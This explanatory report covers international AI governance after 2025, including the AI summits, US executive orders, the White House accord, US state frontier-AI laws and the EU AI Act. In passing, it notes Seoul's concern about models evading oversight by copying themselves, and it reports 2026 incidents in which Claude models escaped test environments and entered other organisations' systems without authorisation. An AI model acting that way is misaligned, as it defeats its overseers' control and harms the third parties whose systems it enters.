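# Global AI governance after the changes in American and European leadership

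## What it means to lead the international governance of AI

International AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and habits by which states and companies coordinate the development and use of artificial intelligence across borders. Most of its texts and bodies date from 2019 or later. Until 2025, the United States and the European Union led much of this work, the US through its companies and its ability to convene other governments, and the EU through law. The second Trump administration, in office since January 2025, rejects global governance of AI, and the EU has since postponed part of its AI Act, a binding law that covers AI across the European market. Whether these changes leave a power vacuum depends on what the leading states were doing before, and for whom.

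### Why states coordinate at all

A government can regulate AI at home on its own, but the most obvious reason to go further is that harm crosses borders. A model that helps somebody build a biological weapon endangers people in countries that had no say over its release. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. Ministers who met in Seoul six months later were more specific. In the texts collected in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, they named models that could help non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by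 copying themselves without permission.

A developer that dislikes one country's law can also avoid it by building elsewhere or by no longer serving that country. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, US Vice President JD Vance (2025) complained that some smaller firms, facing the cost of the EU's privacy law, had chosen to "simply block EU users". Vance meant this as an argument against the law, but it is about as good an argument for similar laws in many countries, since a firm would then gain little by leaving one of them. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make national rules even easier to avoid, because a model lawfully released in one country soon reaches the others.

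Suppose two developers in different countries are racing to release a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability available. Each can spend some months testing its model first, or skip the tests. If both test, each gets a payoff of 3. If both skip, each gets 2. If only one skips, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever its rival does, each developer gets one point more by skipping, so both skip and get 2 instead of 3. A penalty of more than one point for skipping would make testing the better choice for each, but a declaration that testing is good, with no penalty attached, would not change their decision.

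These numbers are invented, and much of the political disagreement is about the true ones. If a company that releases an unsafe model loses its customers, skipping testing may not be profitable, and voluntary measures will be enough. If testing and its paperwork cost more than the accidents they prevent, both firms are better off skipping it and there is no dilemma. The Trump administration leans towards this last view. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, its director of science and technology policy, Michael Kratsios (2026), argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, entrenches incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. European officials take the race more seriously. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the EU's representative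 warned against a race to the bottom at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

### The five leadership functions

Leading the international governance of AI means doing a job that other states rely on. There are five such jobs, and they are worth distinguishing because no state has done all of them.

| Leadership function | What the leader does for others | Who did it at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
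| Convening | Gets governments and companies into one room and sets the agenda | Britain and South Korea (the AI summits, with France next); the G7; the UN; the US (the network of AI safety institutes) |
| Rule-writing | Drafts texts that others sign, copy or must obey | The EU, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 |
| Information | Finds out what AI models can do and tells others | The British and American AI safety institutes; the scientists behind an international safety report; the developers themselves |
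| Access | Decides who gets advanced chips and models, and on what terms | The US |
| Enforcement | Makes it costly to break a rule | The US for its own export controls; the EU, prospectively, inside its own market; nobody for international pledges |

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU and with more member countries. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

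The United States leads fewer international AI initiatives than its weight in AI might suggest. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen international bodies and instruments on AI and coded the United States as the sole leader of only one, the network of safety institutes. Washington did write some rules, including the UN General Assembly resolution on AI that it sponsored and that passed by consensus in March 2024. Other states could have drafted a resolution, but they could not have supplied the chips or given orders to a Californian company.

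The American function was to control access, and the Biden administration was still exercising it days before leaving office. In January 2025 it issued the "diffusion framework", which sorted countries into tiers for the purchase of AI chips. Kratsios complained that this put partners such as India in "a supposed second tier". Information also depended on companies based in the United States. Tanner and colleagues note that the US institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024. Few other governments had frontier developers at home to make agreements with.

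Enforcement was the weakest of the five. The EU AI Act had been in force since August 2024, but none of its prohibitions or duties applied until February 2025. American officials could punish a company for shipping chips to a prohibited buyer, but nobody could punish a government or developer for ignoring a promise it had made at a summit.

### Binding texts, clubs and the regime complex

An instrument is binding if breaching it has legal consequences. Treaties bind the states that ratify them, and the EU AI Act binds companies. A non-binding instrument records what governments say they intend. Officials carefully distinguish the two. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the EU's member states had to approve the draft statement. The secretariat's note, the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), has the subject line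 "Approval of an NBI", the Council's abbreviation for a non-binding instrument.

Non-binding texts can still matter. The usual example is the OECD's AI principles of 2019, which the organisation's members updated in May 2024. The five principles cover inclusive growth and sustainable development; human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness and safety; and accountability. When EU lawmakers needed a legal definition of an AI system, they stayed close to the OECD's, so wording from a voluntary text helps determine which products the EU's law covers.

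International bodies also differ in who may join. A universal body admits any state, while a club admits only those that meet a test, such as shared values, technical capability or region. The Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020 by a group of mostly advanced economies, was a club based on shared values. Its founders committed themselves to AI consistent with human rights and their shared democratic values. It ran expert working groups but wrote no law, and in 2024 its members folded it into the OECD's work on AI. Governments that already agree can go further and faster in a club, but this can disadvantage the countries outside it. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, point out that the OECD principles, the Global Partnership and the EU AI Act all gained momentum without most countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania.

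Guey and colleagues tried to put numbers on this. They scored each of their fifteen cases from 0 to 1 for breadth of membership, and from 0 to 5 for how much machinery it has. A body earns a point for having a published charter, another for a permanent staff, and others for its own money, a way of taking votes and a settled list of members. The OECD principles and the Global Partnership each get 0.5 for breadth and 4 for machinery. The EU AI Act gets 0.33 and 5. The new UN bodies get full marks for breadth and 3 for machinery, and the Bletchley and Seoul summits about 0.6 and 2. They also scored what each body emphasises:

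orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU AI Act scores −2, the OECD principles and the Global Partnership −1, and the UN bodies 0. In this sample, the bodies that screen their members by values are also the ones that stress rights and safety. The exact scores deserve little weight because the researchers scored the founding documents by hand, chose the cases for prominence, and gave the AI Act its 5 for an enforcement apparatus that a voluntary body would not need. The rough ordering still seems right, since the institutions with the most machinery have not had the most members.

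International AI governance is a regime complex, the political science term for a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue with none in charge of the others. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004, in work on plant genetic resources, and it is now the standard description of AI governance. In their review of the literature, Guey and colleagues single out a 2025 study by Geith and colleagues, who coded more than a hundred AI institutions and found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and little division of labour. Cihon and colleagues asked in 2020 whether one central body would do better, and concluded that fragmentation has drawbacks but also lets competing forums experiment. In 2019, Jobin and colleagues compared 84 ethics guidelines and found that authors who invoked the same few principles often meant different things by them.

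A regime complex matters for leadership because a state can leave one forum without causing the others to collapse, and a government that dislikes the rules in one forum can turn to another.

### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

A series of AI summits provides the best record of how leadership has shifted. The series belongs to no organisation, and each host sets its own agenda. The summits' texts and lists of signatories can be compared from one year to the next.

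Britain held the first summit in the series, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The closed meeting focused on the risks of frontier models. Twenty-eight countries and the EU, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They wrote of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies, which might differ from country to country. Every country represented at the summit joined the declaration, and New Zealand followed a year later.

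The Seoul summit, hosted by South Korea and Britain on 21 and 22 May 2024, went into more detail than the Bletchley summit but lost China's backing. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and a statement of intent on the science of AI safety, which led to the network of safety institutes. Sixteen companies, at least one of them Chinese, promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they measure and manage their models' risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Ministers of 27 countries and the EU then promised to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to aim for proposals before the next summit. The United States signed both the leaders' and the ministers' texts. Landi (2024) reported in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* that China took part in the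 talks but did not sign the ministers' statement. Brazil, which had attended the Bletchley summit, is not among the signatories either.

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. The statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. Its priorities were accessibility, openness, jobs, energy and sustainability, with a paragraph on safety near the end. It omits the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul, and the signatories merely "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Non-binding promises usually fail this way, without anyone breaking them, because the next host has other interests.

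The British and American refusals to sign the declaration had little in common. Explaining the British decision in a letter to a fellow member of the House of Lords, Twycross (2025) wrote that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address the harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The American government gave no reasons, as the Law Gazette noted, so its position has to be inferred from Vance's speech at the summit.

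Vance's speech in February 2025 was less absolute than its reputation, since the United States was objecting to a kind of international rule, not to all such rules. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He said that "America cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws on US tech companies". But he also asked for "international regulatory regimes" that foster the technology rather than strangle it.

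The American objection had widened by the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later, where Kratsios told the assembled governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In this view, governance "must be local", and countries that want control over their own AI should buy the best available components, preferably American ones, and build on them. The United States still signed the summit's declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, including the US, China, Russia and Britain, plus the EU and a UN fund for agriculture. (News reports give lower figures because governments were still joining in the days after the summit.) Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand signed in Paris but are not on the Indian list, though this is weaker evidence of disagreement than a refusal to sign would be.

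Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the speech and the signature are compatible because Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. That is probably right, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Paris statement was non-binding too. The difference in wording also helps explain the signature. In Paris the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, and listed better coordination of international governance among their priorities. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "governance", "safety" or "risk". In it, governments "take note of" or "recognize" voluntary platforms and playbooks, with due respect for national sovereignty. The United States did not have to change its position much to sign it. Britain's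 signature is harder to reconcile with its stated objection that the Paris text was vague on governance and security, because the New Delhi text is vaguer on both.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028.

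### What counts as a power vacuum

A power vacuum here means a leadership function that nobody performs. It is easily confused with two other situations, in which another state or body has taken over the function or the same state still performs it on different terms. All three can follow when a leader changes course, and may feel like abandonment to a government that liked the old arrangement. But they call for different responses, and only a vacuum needs someone to step in.

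The definition needs a standard for "perform", because without one any organisation would qualify. A reasonable standard is that other states can use the result: they can attend the meeting, apply the text, read the test result or buy the chip, and rule-breakers expect the penalty. It also matters which states benefit, since a club can perform a function well for its members but not at all for anyone else.

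The job of convening governments on AI passes easily from one country to another. Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted the summit and handed it on, and two more hosts are lined up. In about six weeks of the summer of 2026, Tanner and colleagues count a G7 summit with AI executives at the leaders' table, an American-led meeting on supply chains in Washington, the first UN dialogue open to all 193 member states, two further UN gatherings in Geneva and a Chinese conference in Shanghai. If anything, there are too many meetings for a small foreign ministry to staff. But the subject has changed. The Bletchley summit was about catastrophic risk, while Brookings describes the New Delhi summit, which drew 300,000 people, as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Others have taken over convening on AI in general, but it is much less clear that anyone is still bringing heads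 of government together on the dangers of frontier models.

Access is the clearest example of a leadership function that the United States performs on new terms. It still decides who gets the most advanced American chips and models, but it has repealed the tiers of the diffusion framework and now offers partners export packages and finance.

By this definition, there is a vacuum in the enforcement of international pledges, but it predates the American and European changes of course. Nobody enforced the pledges in 2024 either, so returning to that year's policies would not fill it.

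At Seoul, governments agreed to set thresholds by a specific date, but the summit series then dropped the work. Companies set their own thresholds in their safety frameworks. Governments have not agreed among themselves on a threshold that a developer cannot change when its next model exceeds it.

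## What the United States now asks for and refuses

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. That order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), had required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Revoking it ended the main federal duty to report a frontier model. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and called for a plan to achieve it.

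### From the revocation to Shenzhen

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Kratsios lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships. Under the third, the plan proposes selling allies a full package of American AI, from chips to applications. It also argues that bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7 have produced burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have too much influence over some standards. It calls for American diplomats to stay in these bodies and argue for lighter rules, much as Vance did in Paris in February 2025.

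Washington took a sharper tone at the United Nations that September, when Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. It was apparently still willing to use AI to enforce a treaty. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, with the help of an AI verification system.

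Trump restated the refusal in person on 19 November 2026, before the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen, but reports of his words differ. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, has "robust regulation". The first phrase would mean that he objects to international rules, and the second that he objects to strict rules anywhere. The first fits better with what his officials had been saying for two years, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) also interpreted his remarks that way. In both versions he said that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management. IANS noted that he named no specific rule he wanted withdrawn.

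The United States also holds the G20 presidency for 2026, and the presidency's main text on AI so far is about jobs. The US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated 2 September at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, is a pledge to pay for training and reskilling "on a voluntary basis". It endorses "sector-specific, risk-based approaches to AI deployment", the administration's formula for domestic law, and does not cover testing frontier models or reporting accidents.

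Washington's requests are more concrete than its refusals. It wants other governments to adopt AI quickly, build on American components, regulate by sector if they regulate at all, and avoid applying their rules to American companies. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of economic affairs, told a congressional committee in February 2026 that the United States would "resist the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

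### The case against global rules

Kratsios gave the fullest version of the argument in New Delhi. He said developing countries are falling behind in adopting AI because they lack money and technical staff. If AI improves medicine, farming and schooling as much as he expects, each year of delay does the most harm in the countries least able to bear it, and a forum of 193 states decides slowly. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he said could have brought abundance, but which governments neglected for decades out of fear.

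Kratsios argues that a non-binding international agreement is "purely symbolic" and wastes officials' time, while a binding one takes decisions away from a country's own voters and concentrates control over a technology that a tyrant would want to control. Either way, he thinks a country does better with its own rules, which can suit its courts and hospitals and which its legislature can repeal if they turn out badly. But he also told the summit that both "regulatory and non-regulatory" frameworks are necessary to earn the public's trust, and that updating existing law sector by sector would give companies the certainty they need. Trump's own reason is competition, and he has repeatedly warned that global governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

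The point about adoption is strong, and many governments agree with it. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The comparison with nuclear power is weaker. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material but has never had the power to license a reactor. National regulators, construction costs and public alarm after accidents caused most of the slowdown in nuclear power. That history may be a warning about domestic licensing, but it is little reason to oppose international inspection.

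The dilemma also leaves out agreements that are binding but narrow. Two governments could oblige themselves to warn each other of serious incidents without giving anyone power over their AI policy. Purely local rules do not protect a country from models built elsewhere, and that threat was the main reason to coordinate. If Washington will not accept international rules for its developers, other governments depend on whatever oversight it exercises at home.

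### Executive Order 14409

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models. Federal oversight is based on a June 2026 executive order and an agreement between the president and six companies. Several states have their own laws.

Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) report in *New AI Executive Order* that the White House pulled an earlier version of the order at the last moment, when technology executives had already assembled for the signing. That draft asked developers for up to 90 days of access before release. Industry representatives argued that this would slow their products, and the final text cut the period to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

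The procedure is short enough to follow in the text itself, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at cyber operations, and to set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold. If it does, it is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development.
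3. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the window runs before release to the trusted partners, although EDUCAUSE describes it as running before public release. A developer that stages its release would show the model to the government first, then to selected partners such as banks or utilities, and later to the public. The partners could have the model weeks before the public does, which would give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had the same tool.

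The order gives officials no power to stop a release. Under Section 3(c), it cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It is also unclear what the government should do with a model during the 30 days. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing and that it reduces the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to a consultative role. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American AI safety institute, which does test models. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. It is unclear whether its tests and the NSA's will inform each other.

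The threshold measures only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that could help somebody design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. However, a capability threshold, unlike one based on computing power, keeps its meaning when developers find more efficient ways to train models.

Observers dispute how voluntary the framework is in practice. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that taking part may be close to mandatory, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Events have supported that view. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models, and The National (2026) observed that the White House "has not hesitated to take a regulatory approach" to that company despite its talk of deregulation. Officials can also use contracts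 to put pressure on companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) records that eight leading AI companies had agreed in May to put their technology on the military's classified networks. Tanner and colleagues report that the president then told agencies, in a memorandum of 5 June, to cancel their contracts with any AI company that keeps restricting what officials may do with its models. None of these powers comes from Executive Order 14409, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer will consider them.

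The framework is secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Classifying the hacking benchmark is defensible, since publishing it would help developers train for the test and might help attackers. But that is hardly a reason to withhold the terms on which companies hand over their models.

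### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In the summer of 2026 several companies lost control of their own models during tests. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test environment, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounts. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord in response. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, and xAI is part of SpaceX, which is why later statements list SpaceX instead.)

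The text is very short. Each company promises four layers of control, and on 3 December the White House announced dates for them. Here "alignment" means whether a model pursues what its developer intends.

| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of models in training and use, and keep them out of systems they should not enter | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
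| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an assessment |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports of the teams and auditors, and see that problems are fixed | "Will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

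The wording of the four layers comes from webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes most of the document. The dates come from a White House statement, reproduced in part in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and from Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies agreed on the dates with a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

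Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means it has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories left room for later legislation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps". But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice-President Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

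Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, wrote in Fortune that the auditor clause contains a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her business gives her an interest in strict criteria, but the question is fair, because the third layer requires independence without defining it and the term "auditor or evaluator" is broad. The findings go to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires a company to show them to the government or the public.

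The auditor has to establish only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls that work as designed would pass. The four layers leave each signatory to decide how much risk is too much, a question that governments and companies had at least tried to answer in Seoul in 2024. The minimum standards due in January could change this if all six companies adopt and publish the same ones, but the White House described them as "minimum internal standards", which suggests they will not.

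The accord's reach is also limited. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six, and neither is any foreign developer. The accord changes little for a government in Asia or Africa whose citizens mostly use Chinese open-weight models.

### California, New York and Illinois

The only legal duties in the United States written specifically for frontier developers come from the states, and the administration would like to remove them. In an executive order of December 2025, it sought to replace state AI laws with a single federal policy. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats that order as the companion of the June order. In March 2026 the White House followed with a four-page legislative proposal. AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable* reports that the proposal would have Congress override state laws that impose undue burdens, while leaving states free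 to protect children and to decide where data centres go. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, and by March Congress had twice declined to override them, dropping the idea first from a budget bill and then from the annual defence bill.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained a frontier model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on a new frontier model's risks before deploying it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

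New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and registration has already opened. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law has the same $500 million revenue threshold but a stricter deadline of 72 hours for reporting critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. The White House Accord commits companies to hiring an outside auditor by the end of 2026, but that commitment is not legally binding.

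California's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks may matter more than the fines. It lets a court enforce a promise that a company wrote for itself, which neither the Seoul commitments nor the accord did. But each company decides how demanding its framework is, and penalties for breaking promises give it a reason to promise less. The fines are also small. For the smallest company in the "large" category, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is far less. In the example of two developers racing to release a model, a penalty changed the decision only if it was larger than the gain from skipping the tests. These fines probably are not, so the laws depend more on publicity and on the companies' wish to avoid a lawsuit.

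California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Biden order that Trump revoked. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days. In 2023 no developer was known to have trained a model with that much computation, and the threshold was meant to cover the next generation of models.

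The threshold of 10²⁶ operations no longer covers all the leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, so it still needs a framework and its staff keep their protection. But it must report before deployment only for a frontier model, and a more capable model trained with less compute may not be one. The definition counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) along with the original run, which brings some models back above the threshold, though outsiders can rarely check the total. California's technology department must review the definitions every year from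 2027, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to make.

### Withdrawal, or leadership on other terms

AI Central describes the March proposal as one of three Western "retreats", alongside the EU's revision of its AI Act and Britain's abandoned copyright plan. Officials in Washington would say that they are leading, and that critics mistake a change of agenda for a withdrawal. If the United States has withdrawn, other states should find less and less American work they can use. If it is leading on different terms, they should be attending its meetings, signing its texts and accepting its conditions.

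The second reading fits the American record on convening better. In June 2026, 34 other countries signed a statement on AI at the summit of Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on supply chains. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States took part at working level in the UN's dialogue about ten days later, where a senior adviser from Kratsios's office spoke about adoption and growth. The administration could have skipped the dialogue, but it sent a relatively junior official to make its case. On the dangers of frontier models, though, it has convened companies in Washington and left out other governments.

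The United States now influences international rules largely by keeping them voluntary. MeriTalk points out that the New Delhi declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", language that matches the administration's position. American diplomats may not have secured that wording, since India had its own reasons for wanting a summit about adoption. Still, the administration rejects global governance, and the text matches its preferences even though China and most of Europe endorsed it. In New Delhi, Kratsios also announced an initiative to develop industry-led standards for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. If companies around the world adopt those standards, the United States will in effect have written the rules for agents.

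Access to chips and models fits the second reading too, since the administration can take the technology away as well as offer it.

The federal government has shown that it can force a developer to withdraw a model within days, which no international body could do and which the Biden administration never attempted. But it acted under export law, for reasons of national security, and without a published standard that companies or allies could use to know what to expect next time. Other governments can see that Washington is able to restrain its developers, but they have no way to ask it to do so on their behalf.

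The argument that the United States has withdrawn is strongest on information. American officials probably know more about unreleased models than they did in 2024, since CAISI now has agreements with five developers instead of two and the NSA has its own benchmark, but less of what they know reaches anyone else. The benchmark is classified, the access framework is confidential, and the accord's auditors report to company boards. The order allows the government to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention allies. A foreign health ministry that wants to know the risks of a new American model can read the report that the developer publishes under Californian law, if the model used enough computing power to require one.

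## How European AI rules reach other countries

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the EU's rules for the most capable models mainly bind companies based outside Europe. The rules can also protect people outside Europe if companies find it easier to follow them everywhere or if other parliaments copy them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this spread the Brussels effect in 2012 and included privacy and chemicals among her examples. The effect for AI depends on which parts of the AI Act now apply and on how much it costs a company to treat Europeans differently.

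### What the AI Act requires

The Act sorts most AI by its use. It bans nine practices outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet (European Commission, *AI Act*).

Companies may sell two groups of high-risk AI systems if they meet the Act's conditions. Annex III covers sensitive uses such as sorting job applications, scoring credit and marking exams. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, when AI serves a safety function in them. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and show that it conforms to the Act. Systems outside these groups face at most transparency requirements. For example, chatbot providers must make sure users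 know they are talking to a machine, and providers of image generators must mark the output as artificial.

The EU AI Act mainly regulates AI systems according to their use. This approach is hard to apply to a model with hundreds of uses, so legislators added a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. These can do a wide range of tasks competently, and other companies can build them into their own products. Every provider must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If a model carries "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

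The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. A provider can try to show that a model above the EU threshold lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, so using less computation does not automatically exempt a capable model.

### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

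The Act gives little detail on how to test a model or when a risk is too high. Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice to supply this detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and the one on safety and security is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing and following the Code. Otherwise, it must find another way to prove that it meets the same legal duties.

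Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including Anthropic, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of the leading Chinese open-weight models, are not on the list either.

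The Code has limited legal weight. Only a formally recognised European technical standard gives a company a legal presumption that it complies, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The Code also lets each signatory decide how much risk it will accept. California's law has the same weakness, though in Europe an official can challenge the company's reasoning.

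That official works for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The duties on these models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, lists the Commission's main powers as evaluating a model, restricting access to it in Europe, and fining the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

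The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted more fully in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

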